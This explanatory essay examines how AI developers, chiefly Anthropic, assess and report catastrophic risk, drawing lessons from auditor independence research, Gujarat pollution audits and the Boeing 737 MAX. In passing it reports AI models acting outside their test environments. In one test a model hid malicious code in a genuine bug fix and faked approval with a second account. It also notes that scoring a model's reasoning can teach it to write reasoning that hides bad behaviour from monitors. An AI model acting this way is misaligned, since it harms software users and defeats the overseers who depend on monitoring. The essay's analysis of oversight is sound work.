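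Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

One problem with a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to Kaplan's figures, given in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

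Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and it would give up almost nothing by doing so. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. A competent auditor would catch that, but might find it harder to judge a company that changed what its models predict, or how it divides text into tokens, and could give a plausible research reason.

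Log-perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so it can mislead even when every developer is honest. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, and the values of −ln *p* add up to 700 for each. If one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than OpenAI's because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Testers can fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens and giving every company the same text.

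Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would give companies more reason to improve their models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. The limit could therefore make some models more dangerous even if companies obeyed it honestly.

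Larsen and colleagues share part of this concern. They think further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone agreed to relax it, models could improve very quickly. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raised the same problem. As with the company that kept its computing power flat, a measure of present progress would not capture how much a company could speed up later.

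Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect it to slow progress somewhat, and other limits could follow. Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan would track perplexity along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Testing finished models too would weaken the incentive to move work into reinforcement learning, because a company could no longer avoid the limit that way.

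### Making thresholds harder to influence

Developers can keep a threshold's wording fixed while changing the tests, since a fixed test becomes less useful as models improve. For example, Astra already has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test cannot show whether Astra's successor is better. When a developer replaces a test, it can run the old and new versions on the same model so that readers can distinguish a change in the test from a change in the model. If it has to reword the threshold, it can report whether its latest model would cross the threshold under each wording.

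Earlier triggers would make it less expensive for a company to declare honestly that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could no longer rule out that the model was Critical, more than three weeks before it confirmed the finding. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. The old threshold for entry-level research work could be one of them. If the full response costs $1 billion and is triggered all at once, a single borderline judgment decides whether the company spends $1 billion. If the response is split into five equal steps, each judgment decides whether it spends $200 million, and the company starts work on its safeguards sooner.

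Using several measures makes gaming harder, but only if a model doesn't have to cross all of them. Suppose three independent measures each have a 70% chance of identifying a dangerous model. At least one will identify it 97% of the time, but all three will only 34% of the time. Acting on any one measure also causes more false alarms. If each measure wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time, at least one will do so 27% of the time.

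Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss a similar choice in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and they expect companies to relabel their work to get round the limit. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Accepting some false alarms also makes sense for a threshold that triggers more tests or monitoring. A long pause is much more disruptive, so a developer might reasonably want several measures to show that the threshold has been crossed before pausing.

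Capability thresholds do little to constrain a developer that can change them whenever a model comes close to crossing one. Changes to Anthropic's policy need approval only from its board, and the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic could let stricter thresholds take effect immediately, but require an outside body's consent for looser ones and apply the looser ones only to models it has not yet started training.

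## Deciding who makes and checks the assessment

The two people who approve Anthropic's risk reports also decide what the company does next. This gives them a conflict of interest, because their duty to judge the risk honestly may conflict with their own interests and the company's. The problem affects any safety assessment, but it gets worse when assessors consider how the risk would change with the company's own choices, because they need figures that few outsiders can check.

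In the example of developers A and B, outsiders can test A's model, but not how B would behave or how dangerous B's model would become if A held back. The original estimates for that case were a 0.2 probability that B releases its model and a 2% risk if it does. The total risk is then 0.4%, compared with 2.6% if A releases. A's assessors could reverse this conclusion without misreporting any test results. If they changed the estimates to 0.7 and 4%, the total risk of holding back would be 2.8%, and releasing would look safer.

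A also has a large stake in those two figures. The 4% depends on how much good A does by staying at the frontier, and people who chose to work at A, and may own shares in it, are likely to think it does a lot. Assessors also have to rely more on their own judgement as tests become less informative. Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its August 2026 assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

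### Dishonesty and unnoticed bias

A's assessors could believe 0.2 but write 0.7, or they could come to believe 0.7. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that sincere bias is far more common than corruption among auditors, the accountants who check companies' finances. They call the gradual development of this bias "moral seduction". They were writing after a series of scandals in which auditors had approved misleading accounts, including those of WorldCom, which later cut its reported profits by $9 billion.

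Psychologists have found that people with a stake in a conclusion, including professionals, look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An auditor signing off a client's accounts is in that position, as is a chief executive signing a report drafted by staff.

Bias can also build up from year to year. Moore and colleagues suggest that an auditor might first accept a barely permissible accounting practice. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are hiding the problem together. This is a hypothesis about how accounting scandals develop, but a developer that has rated several models as low-risk has a similar reason to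 rate the next one the same way.

Fines deter people who know they are lying, but assessors who sincerely believe a biased estimate don't expect to be fined. Investigators who look for an incriminating email may find nothing, because nobody intended to deceive. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found in experiments that being affiliated with an interested party shifted people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective.

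The evidence about real auditors was weaker. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 70% of their profits from consulting and other non-audit services, but studies disagreed about whether large consulting fees biased audits. Only indirect evidence suggested that audits got worse because clients could hire and fire their auditors. Testing this properly required changing who hired the auditors and then comparing their reports with the truth.

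### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and report to the plant and the regulator.

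Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. This was despite rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

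The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineering colleges to recheck 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
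- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect it. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% of plants were above it.

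| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over rechecks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors under the old system had apparently been inventing readings just low enough to pass without attracting attention. The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting continued, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

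About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues say this happened because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Plants had good reason to fear those penalties, since the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

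Because the same plants got all four changes, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes needed one another. Without rechecks of the readings, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with rechecks. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began, which suggests it had its own effect.

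This is strong evidence about deliberate misreporting, since someone who makes up a reading knows it, but weaker evidence about assessors who believe what they write. Rechecking also worked because a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later. Suppose a reviewer expects to gain $100,000 in future work by pleasing developer A, and would lose $1 million if caught misstating a result. A 20% chance of a recheck makes the expected loss $200,000, which is more than the reviewer would gain. This deterrent works for A's test scores, which another team can reproduce, but not for A's claims about what B would have done, because nobody can recheck them.

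### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some regulators let a company's own staff do part of the checking. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than most officials do, but the manufacturer pays them. The FAA relied on this system for Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

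A 2020 investigation by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

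Both kinds of distortion probably contributed. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But many engineers had relied in good faith on the four-second assumption, which was standard in the industry. Congress responded by keeping the system of delegation and strengthening it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and it can penalise managers who interfere with their work.

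Boeing is a single case that people study because it went wrong, and commercial flying had become very safe while regulators were delegating much of the certification work. Aviation officials also have detailed standards and long accident records to check a manufacturer against, and AI regulators have neither. No one certifying the 737 MAX had to estimate whether a competitor would build a more dangerous aircraft if Boeing stopped. The case is a useful warning about test results that stay inside a company, but it offers little help in judging a developer's estimates about its rivals.

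### Who approves and reviews Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's experts draft each risk report, collect criticism from colleagues and usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

Anthropic's policy also sets some checks on these two people. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can send their reports to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

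A full external review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past its threshold for automated research, and the report is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not tell whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is that heavily redacted.

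The Trust can also ask for a review of any report. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi, who thought it should at least do so next time.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but it has to consult the board and get the Trust's approval. The reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can give misleading results. The reviewing organisation, the people involved and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may have a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams that depend entirely on AI developers for their income and reputation. Because the Trust can reject its choice, Anthropic has less control than the plants had in Gujarat. But the rules don't settle who pays the reviewers or how long they serve.

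Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes to move towards having reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report. Until then, a critical review may improve the next report, but it will often come too late to affect the decision it examines.

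### METR's review of the February report

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before. In a pilot, METR (2025) judged the company's redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places (METR, 2026).

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was more critical. It examined Anthropic's February conclusion that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of models' ability to work independently had become too easy, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

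The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Even if all 16 people had ticked that box, this could not have established that the risk was very low.

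Five of them first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five never answered the question directly, so Anthropic could count only 15 people as having rejected the idea. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey, because it corrects people who overestimated the model but not those who underestimated it.

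METR also criticised the survey's framing of its questions. Employees were told that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

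The main gap in Anthropic's argument, which a better survey would not have fixed, was that it treated ruling out full automation as enough. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

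METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR's agreement does little to vindicate the original decision, because the evidence from public use didn't exist when Anthropic released the model.

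METR reported that Anthropic responded by planning two corrections. It would make clear that one employee had not answered directly, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for the expected changes. In its summary, METR (2026) advised people to read the original. The corrections would make the report more accurate but would not address METR's main objections.

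The people who designed the survey seem to have expected to rule out a danger and chosen their questions accordingly, as the research on unnoticed bias would predict. The review contains no evidence that anyone at Anthropic lied.

Under the terms of this pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed publication without redactions. Even an unused veto can lead reviewers to soften their criticism, and METR wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive information in future. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, had better terms. METR (2026) explained when it announced the results that the companies could decide which confidential evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also told readers that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart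 from exceptions it noted.

### What laws and the White House accord require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. It can therefore punish a developer for lying about its risks, but it does much less to address sincere overconfidence.

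New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. As signed, it doesn't require an outside audit of risk assessments either.

European rules go further. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must have independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Developers choose the evaluators but must send a detailed report to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself and to appoint independent experts to do so. If the Commission uses that power, the result will be closer to the reformed system in Gujarat than any of the other rules are.

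In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment implements a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may have to agree with their clients on what to check. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will also repeat the main weakness of Gujarat's old system.

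An internal safety team has a different weakness, which is that the company's leaders can overrule it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations about Enron's accounts. In their article on auditors, Moore and colleagues call for legal protection for such groups. At an AI developer, that could include the safety team's right to take a dispute to the board or a regulator without the chief executive's permission.

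### What developers can do better than outsiders

Developers have good reasons to assess their own models. They have the complete logs, the unreleased models and the training details, and they can find mistakes that would be almost invisible from outside. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a mistake that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on its models. An outsider who checked only the reasoning in the February report could not have found this.

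But Anthropic's own staff had also missed it for eleven months. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had acted outside their test environments, and pointed out that the first had gone unnoticed for about three months. The company began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic told him that its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour, and he replied that nobody outside could test this while it withheld the logs. A company may not use the information it has access to, and it can share much of that information with a reviewer.

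Expertise is harder to share. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing risk reports. The people who know most about the newest models often work for the companies that build them, and may hope to return to those companies after working as reviewers. Moore and colleagues identify such movement between auditors and clients as a threat to independence.

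Outside review also takes time. METR began its review on March 6 and shared the finished versions with Anthropic on April 27, more than seven weeks later. Neither the review nor the section it examined applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. If every release had to wait for a review of that length, companies would have a strong incentive to choose faster, less thorough reviewers.

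These advantages are a good reason for developers to write the first assessment, but they don't show that the people who wrote or approved it should also have the final say.

### Rules for outside reviewers

**Payment.** Developers could pay into a common fund, which would give reviewers a fixed fee whatever they concluded. The six companies in the accord could set up such a fund without waiting for legislation. The fee has to cover the cost of careful work, or reviewers will skip tests as Gujarat's auditors skipped measurements. Reviewers funded by donations don't depend on developers for money, but they may still soften their criticism if a company can refuse them access next time. A contract guaranteeing access for several years would help.

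Random assignment would be difficult because it needs a large pool of reviewers. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and far fewer organisations can assess an advanced AI model. A developer could instead propose several candidates and let an outside body choose one for a fixed term, perhaps three years, during which the developer could not dismiss the reviewer. Changing reviewers after that would make it easier to admit old mistakes. But the new reviewers would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning, so it would make sense to have two teams and replace them in different years.

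Reviewers also need to choose what they examine. If a company picks the evidence, it can steer an honest reviewer towards a favourable conclusion without intending to. Reviewers could read sensitive logs on the company's premises to reduce the risk of leaks, and a separate team could rerun a random sample of the tests. To save time, reviewers could check the few most important claims before a release and finish the full review afterwards.

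Before a review is published, the developer has a legitimate interest in removing trade secrets and instructions that could help an attacker, but it doesn't need a veto over publication to do that. The reviewer can state whether the removed material affected the conclusions, as METR did, and the developer can publish a reply alongside the review.

None of these rules makes B's reaction measurable, so reviewers could write down their own estimate of it before they see A's, since people are more careful with their own proposals than with someone else's. Suppose A estimates a 0.7 probability that B releases if A holds back, and the reviewers estimate 0.3. With the other original numbers unchanged, A's release adds 1.2 points of risk by A's estimate and 2.0 by the reviewers'. If A's leaders would accept at most 1.5 points, the decision depends on whose estimate is right, and A would have to explain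 publicly why it trusts its own.

The reviewers might be biased too, especially if they have built their careers on warning about AI. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people reason more self-critically when they answer to experts whose respect they need and whose views they can't easily guess. A reviewer known to approve or object to everything would give A's assessors less reason to question their own figures.

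## Checking a published assessment: Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026

Readers who can't see a developer's logs can still check how it got from its evidence to its decision. Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 suit this exercise because the company set out much of its reasoning in them. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. What does the developer compare the risk with?
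2. Which of its own choices does it vary?
3. Does it estimate its effect on rivals?
4. Does it hold benefits to the same standard of evidence as harms?
5. Does it compare going ahead with slowing down or not releasing?
6. What finding would change its decision?

### How the ratings changed

Anthropic published the second report on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web. If the August ratings in thezvi's detailed account are set beside the ones Anthropic gave in February, three of the four are worse:

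| Danger | February | August | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models (renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low | Recent cybersecurity incidents |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | The most concrete tests no longer register improvements |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible | Filters had been off for contractors for eleven months |
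| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change |

Commentary can mislead even on simple points like these. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's cybersecurity reading of the report, says the automated-research rating stayed at "low", but Anthropic had rated that risk "very low" in February.

The same commentary explains the first row of the table. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 and other models with safeguards off and internet access on. It ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten of them a model acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for it. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very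 low", but raised the rating anyway. That was sensible, because surprises like this suggest that the argument may have left something out.

The increase in the risk rating since February, shown in the third row, is at least partly a correction. The filters had been off since May 2025, so the February rating was already too favourable, and Anthropic changed that rating to "low" as well.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing much of this. It also disclosed that in 5.1% of the training episodes for one model, Mythos Preview, the scoring accidentally took the model's written reasoning into account. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour. thezvi had been sceptical of the reports and now thinks he was wrong. But Williams and Freund note that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

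### What Anthropic compared the risk with

In August, Anthropic again rated both marginal and absolute risk, and it also gave probabilities for novel weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that any one well-resourced group or state would attempt to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or not.

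Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for a single group. The overall estimates that thezvi reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, are ten times as high at both ends, which is what ten such groups would produce.

thezvi asks whether the chance of success depends on how much help AI gives. If it does, readers need two success rates, one with Claude and one without. Suppose a group would succeed 2% of the time without Claude and 3% with it. The risk would then be half as high again because of Claude, but a single success rate would hide this.

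The calculation is still useful because it shows that a risk described as "low" can include a 1 in 50 chance per decade of an event worse than COVID-19, which is serious by most standards. It also shows that Anthropic is willing to publish very uncertain estimates, since the highest here is 400 times the lowest. Anthropic could give an equally rough range for its effect on rivals.

### Which choices Anthropic varied

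The ratings mostly describe the models and safeguards Anthropic had at the time. Its August analysis of misalignment covers only existing models, including the unreleased Model 2, so it doesn't show how the risk would change with a larger training run. In February, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment "to date" passed a cost-benefit test, but that conclusion doesn't cover the company's next decision.

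In practice, Anthropic varied release more than any other choice. It offers the same model as Mythos 5, which is available by invitation through a programme for securing important software, and as Fable 5, which is on general release with broader filters. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company delayed the model's general release until those filters were ready because its tests had shown a large advance in hacking ability.

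Readers could learn more if Anthropic rated each option separately. Suppose the yearly risk of a serious attack were 0.1% with invitation-only access, 0.2% with general release and filters, and 1% with general release and no filters. A single rating of "low" for the current arrangement would not show that the filters were preventing most of the harm, or how much the risk would rise if they failed.

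### Acceleration in the February report

Anthropic discussed its effect on other developers in a separate section near the end of the February report. It accepted that even if the direct risks from its own models were low, it might be helping others build similarly dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

Anthropic gave three reasons why faster progress might raise the risk. Researchers would have less time to study models capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. Developers would get fewer chances to improve their safeguards before AI became much more powerful. Society would have less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it.

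It also gave three reasons on the other side. Democracies might keep their lead over authoritarian states. Advanced AI would be more likely to come from methods like today's, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And advanced AI would arrive when there was less computing hardware than there might be later. With more hardware available, progress could speed up even more once AI became powerful, and whoever controlled the AI could gain a larger advantage.

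Whether these arguments work depends on which developers are speeding up. Anthropic's best evidence of acceleration is its accusation that Chinese companies trained on Claude's answers. If that helped them catch up, it reduced the lead that Anthropic hoped faster progress would preserve. The argument about hardware also depends on more than faster progress. Anthropic says that its purchases of computing power increase the supply, so it may be helping to create the abundance it worries about.

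Anthropic called acceleration one of the "meaningful caveats to the conclusions about low risk", without deciding whether it is good or bad overall. The caveat appears again in the final judgement on page 91, after the statement that risks are low. The summary on page 11 gives the same verdict in nearly the same words but omits the caveat, as does the table of ratings just before the summary. Someone who read only the summary would think Anthropic was more certain than it was.

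Even on page 91, the caveat doesn't change the verdict. Anthropic doesn't estimate how large the effect on rivals might be, or how large it would have to be to reverse the verdict.

Anthropic's policy makes this gap harder to close. Acceleration doesn't count towards the ratings, so they can stay low however much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. If they stay low, Anthropic doesn't have to publish the comparison with competitors that a finding of high risk can trigger.

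### What Anthropic did about acceleration

The caveat did influence one later decision. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it added safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. The model's system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, cites the February section on acceleration as the reason.

Anthropic applies these safeguards without telling the user. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking or biology, a weaker model answers and the user gets a notice. For requests about building frontier models, Fable 5 still answers, but Anthropic makes it less effective, for example by altering the prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure doesn't measure how much the safeguards slow a rival down, because a few requests from a leading laboratory could matter more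 than thousands from hobbyists.

In August, Anthropic went further on distillation. It counted an attack as successful if the attacker collected roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a model trained on them became better at coding, hacking or biology tasks that Anthropic considers high-risk.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes two defences. Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. It also uses a small model, Haiku 4.5, to paraphrase much of the text that Claude writes between tool uses, because that text can also contain useful reasoning. To test the defences, Anthropic trained other models on Claude's transcripts and measured how much those models improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

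This test is the closest Anthropic comes in either report to measuring its effect on rivals, because it varies one of the company's own choices and shows what happens to someone else's model. But at the coverage date, the defences applied only to Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against people deliberately trying to get round them.

To estimate the change in risk from this test's result, an assessor would also need to know how many transcripts rivals obtain, how much sooner they release a dangerous model as a result, and how well they protect that model. These defences also don't address the other ways Anthropic says it may speed up the field, such as encouraging investment. thezvi would add that companies push harder when they fall behind, which he thinks has strongly affected OpenAI.

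Anthropic did consider how attackers might react to its defences. It expects attackers to have more reason to steal its models' weights as it makes other ways of copying the models more expensive. It would need to reason the same way about how rivals' release decisions might change in response to its actions.

### When a small effect on rivals matters

Anthropic says that acceleration is hard to quantify, but a rough calculation can show when it matters. The figures here are invented. Suppose developer A's models carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe over some period, which A rates as low. Its rivals' models together carry a risk of either 1% or 10%, and A's work changes that risk by a small proportion. For example, a 5% increase would turn a 10% risk into 10.5%.

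| A's effect on rivals' risk | Risk A adds if rivals carry 1% | Risk A adds if rivals carry 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 5% | 0.15 points | −0.30 points |
| No effect | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
| Raises it by 1% | 0.21 points | 0.30 points |
| Raises it by 5% | 0.25 points | 0.70 points |

If rivals' models are fairly safe, A's direct risk is a good guide to the total, and the "low" rating still holds. If rivals' models are dangerous, a 5% effect on their risk is larger than all the direct risk from A's own models. The effect on rivals equals A's direct risk at 2% of their risk in the dangerous case and at 20% in the safer one.

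Anthropic's case for staying in front depends on other developers being less careful. But the more dangerous those developers are, the more harm Anthropic does by speeding them up, and the less readers can conclude from a low risk rating for its own models.

The same calculation can include the benefits of staying in front. Suppose A's safety methods spread to rivals and lower their risk by 1–4%, while acceleration raises it by 1–5%. The net effect is then between a 3% fall and a 4% rise. If rivals carry a 10% risk, A's total contribution is between −0.1 and 0.6 percentage points. If A's leaders would accept at most 0.5 points, they can't be sure of the right decision. If rivals carry a 1% risk, the range is 0.17 to 0.24 points, which is entirely below that limit, so A can go ahead without knowing its influence more precisely.

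A developer could publish a table like this without claiming to know which row is correct. Readers would see which assumption the verdict depends on and could put in their own figures.

### The evidence for benefits

Anthropic began its case for remaining a frontier company with a good rule, which was to count only its own effects beyond those of the industry as a whole. In February, it described three kinds of benefit: putting AI to especially good uses, making safety practices easy enough for others to adopt, and informing the public and governments about AI.

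Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for non-profits and more than 10,000 scientists who had used its research literature search tools in the previous 28 days. Anthropic also pointed to safety methods that other developers use and to its support for California's law on AI transparency. These examples show that Anthropic does useful things, but most don't measure how much good resulted. Similarly, counting the people who asked Claude about viruses would not be an acceptable way to estimate the risk of biological weapons.

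The examples also need a baseline. If 8,000 of those scientists would otherwise have used an equally good tool from a rival, Anthropic's contribution is the help it gave the other 2,000. Developers make the same argument about harm when they say that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. If that argument reduces the harm attributed to Anthropic's models, it should also reduce the benefits attributed to them.

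Anthropic's case is stronger for the benefits of safety research and policy advice, which are harder to replace. It could advise governments on dangerous abilities partly because it had built models with those abilities. But many outside groups also do safety research, and Anthropic did not estimate how much of its own would stop if it were six months behind the frontier.

In February, Anthropic said that if risks rose, it might have to rely more on the case for its benefits. By August, it had raised three risk ratings. According to thezvi, the benefits it then claimed included its refusal to let governments use Claude for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state AI laws, its publication of the risk reports, its strong safeguards, and its delayed release of Mythos Preview.

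Anthropic's risk ratings already take into account how its safeguards reduce the danger from its own models, so counting those safeguards again as benefits of staying at the frontier would count them twice. Anthropic needed to delay Mythos only because it had built it. The programme to secure important software is different, because it can also protect people against other companies' models.

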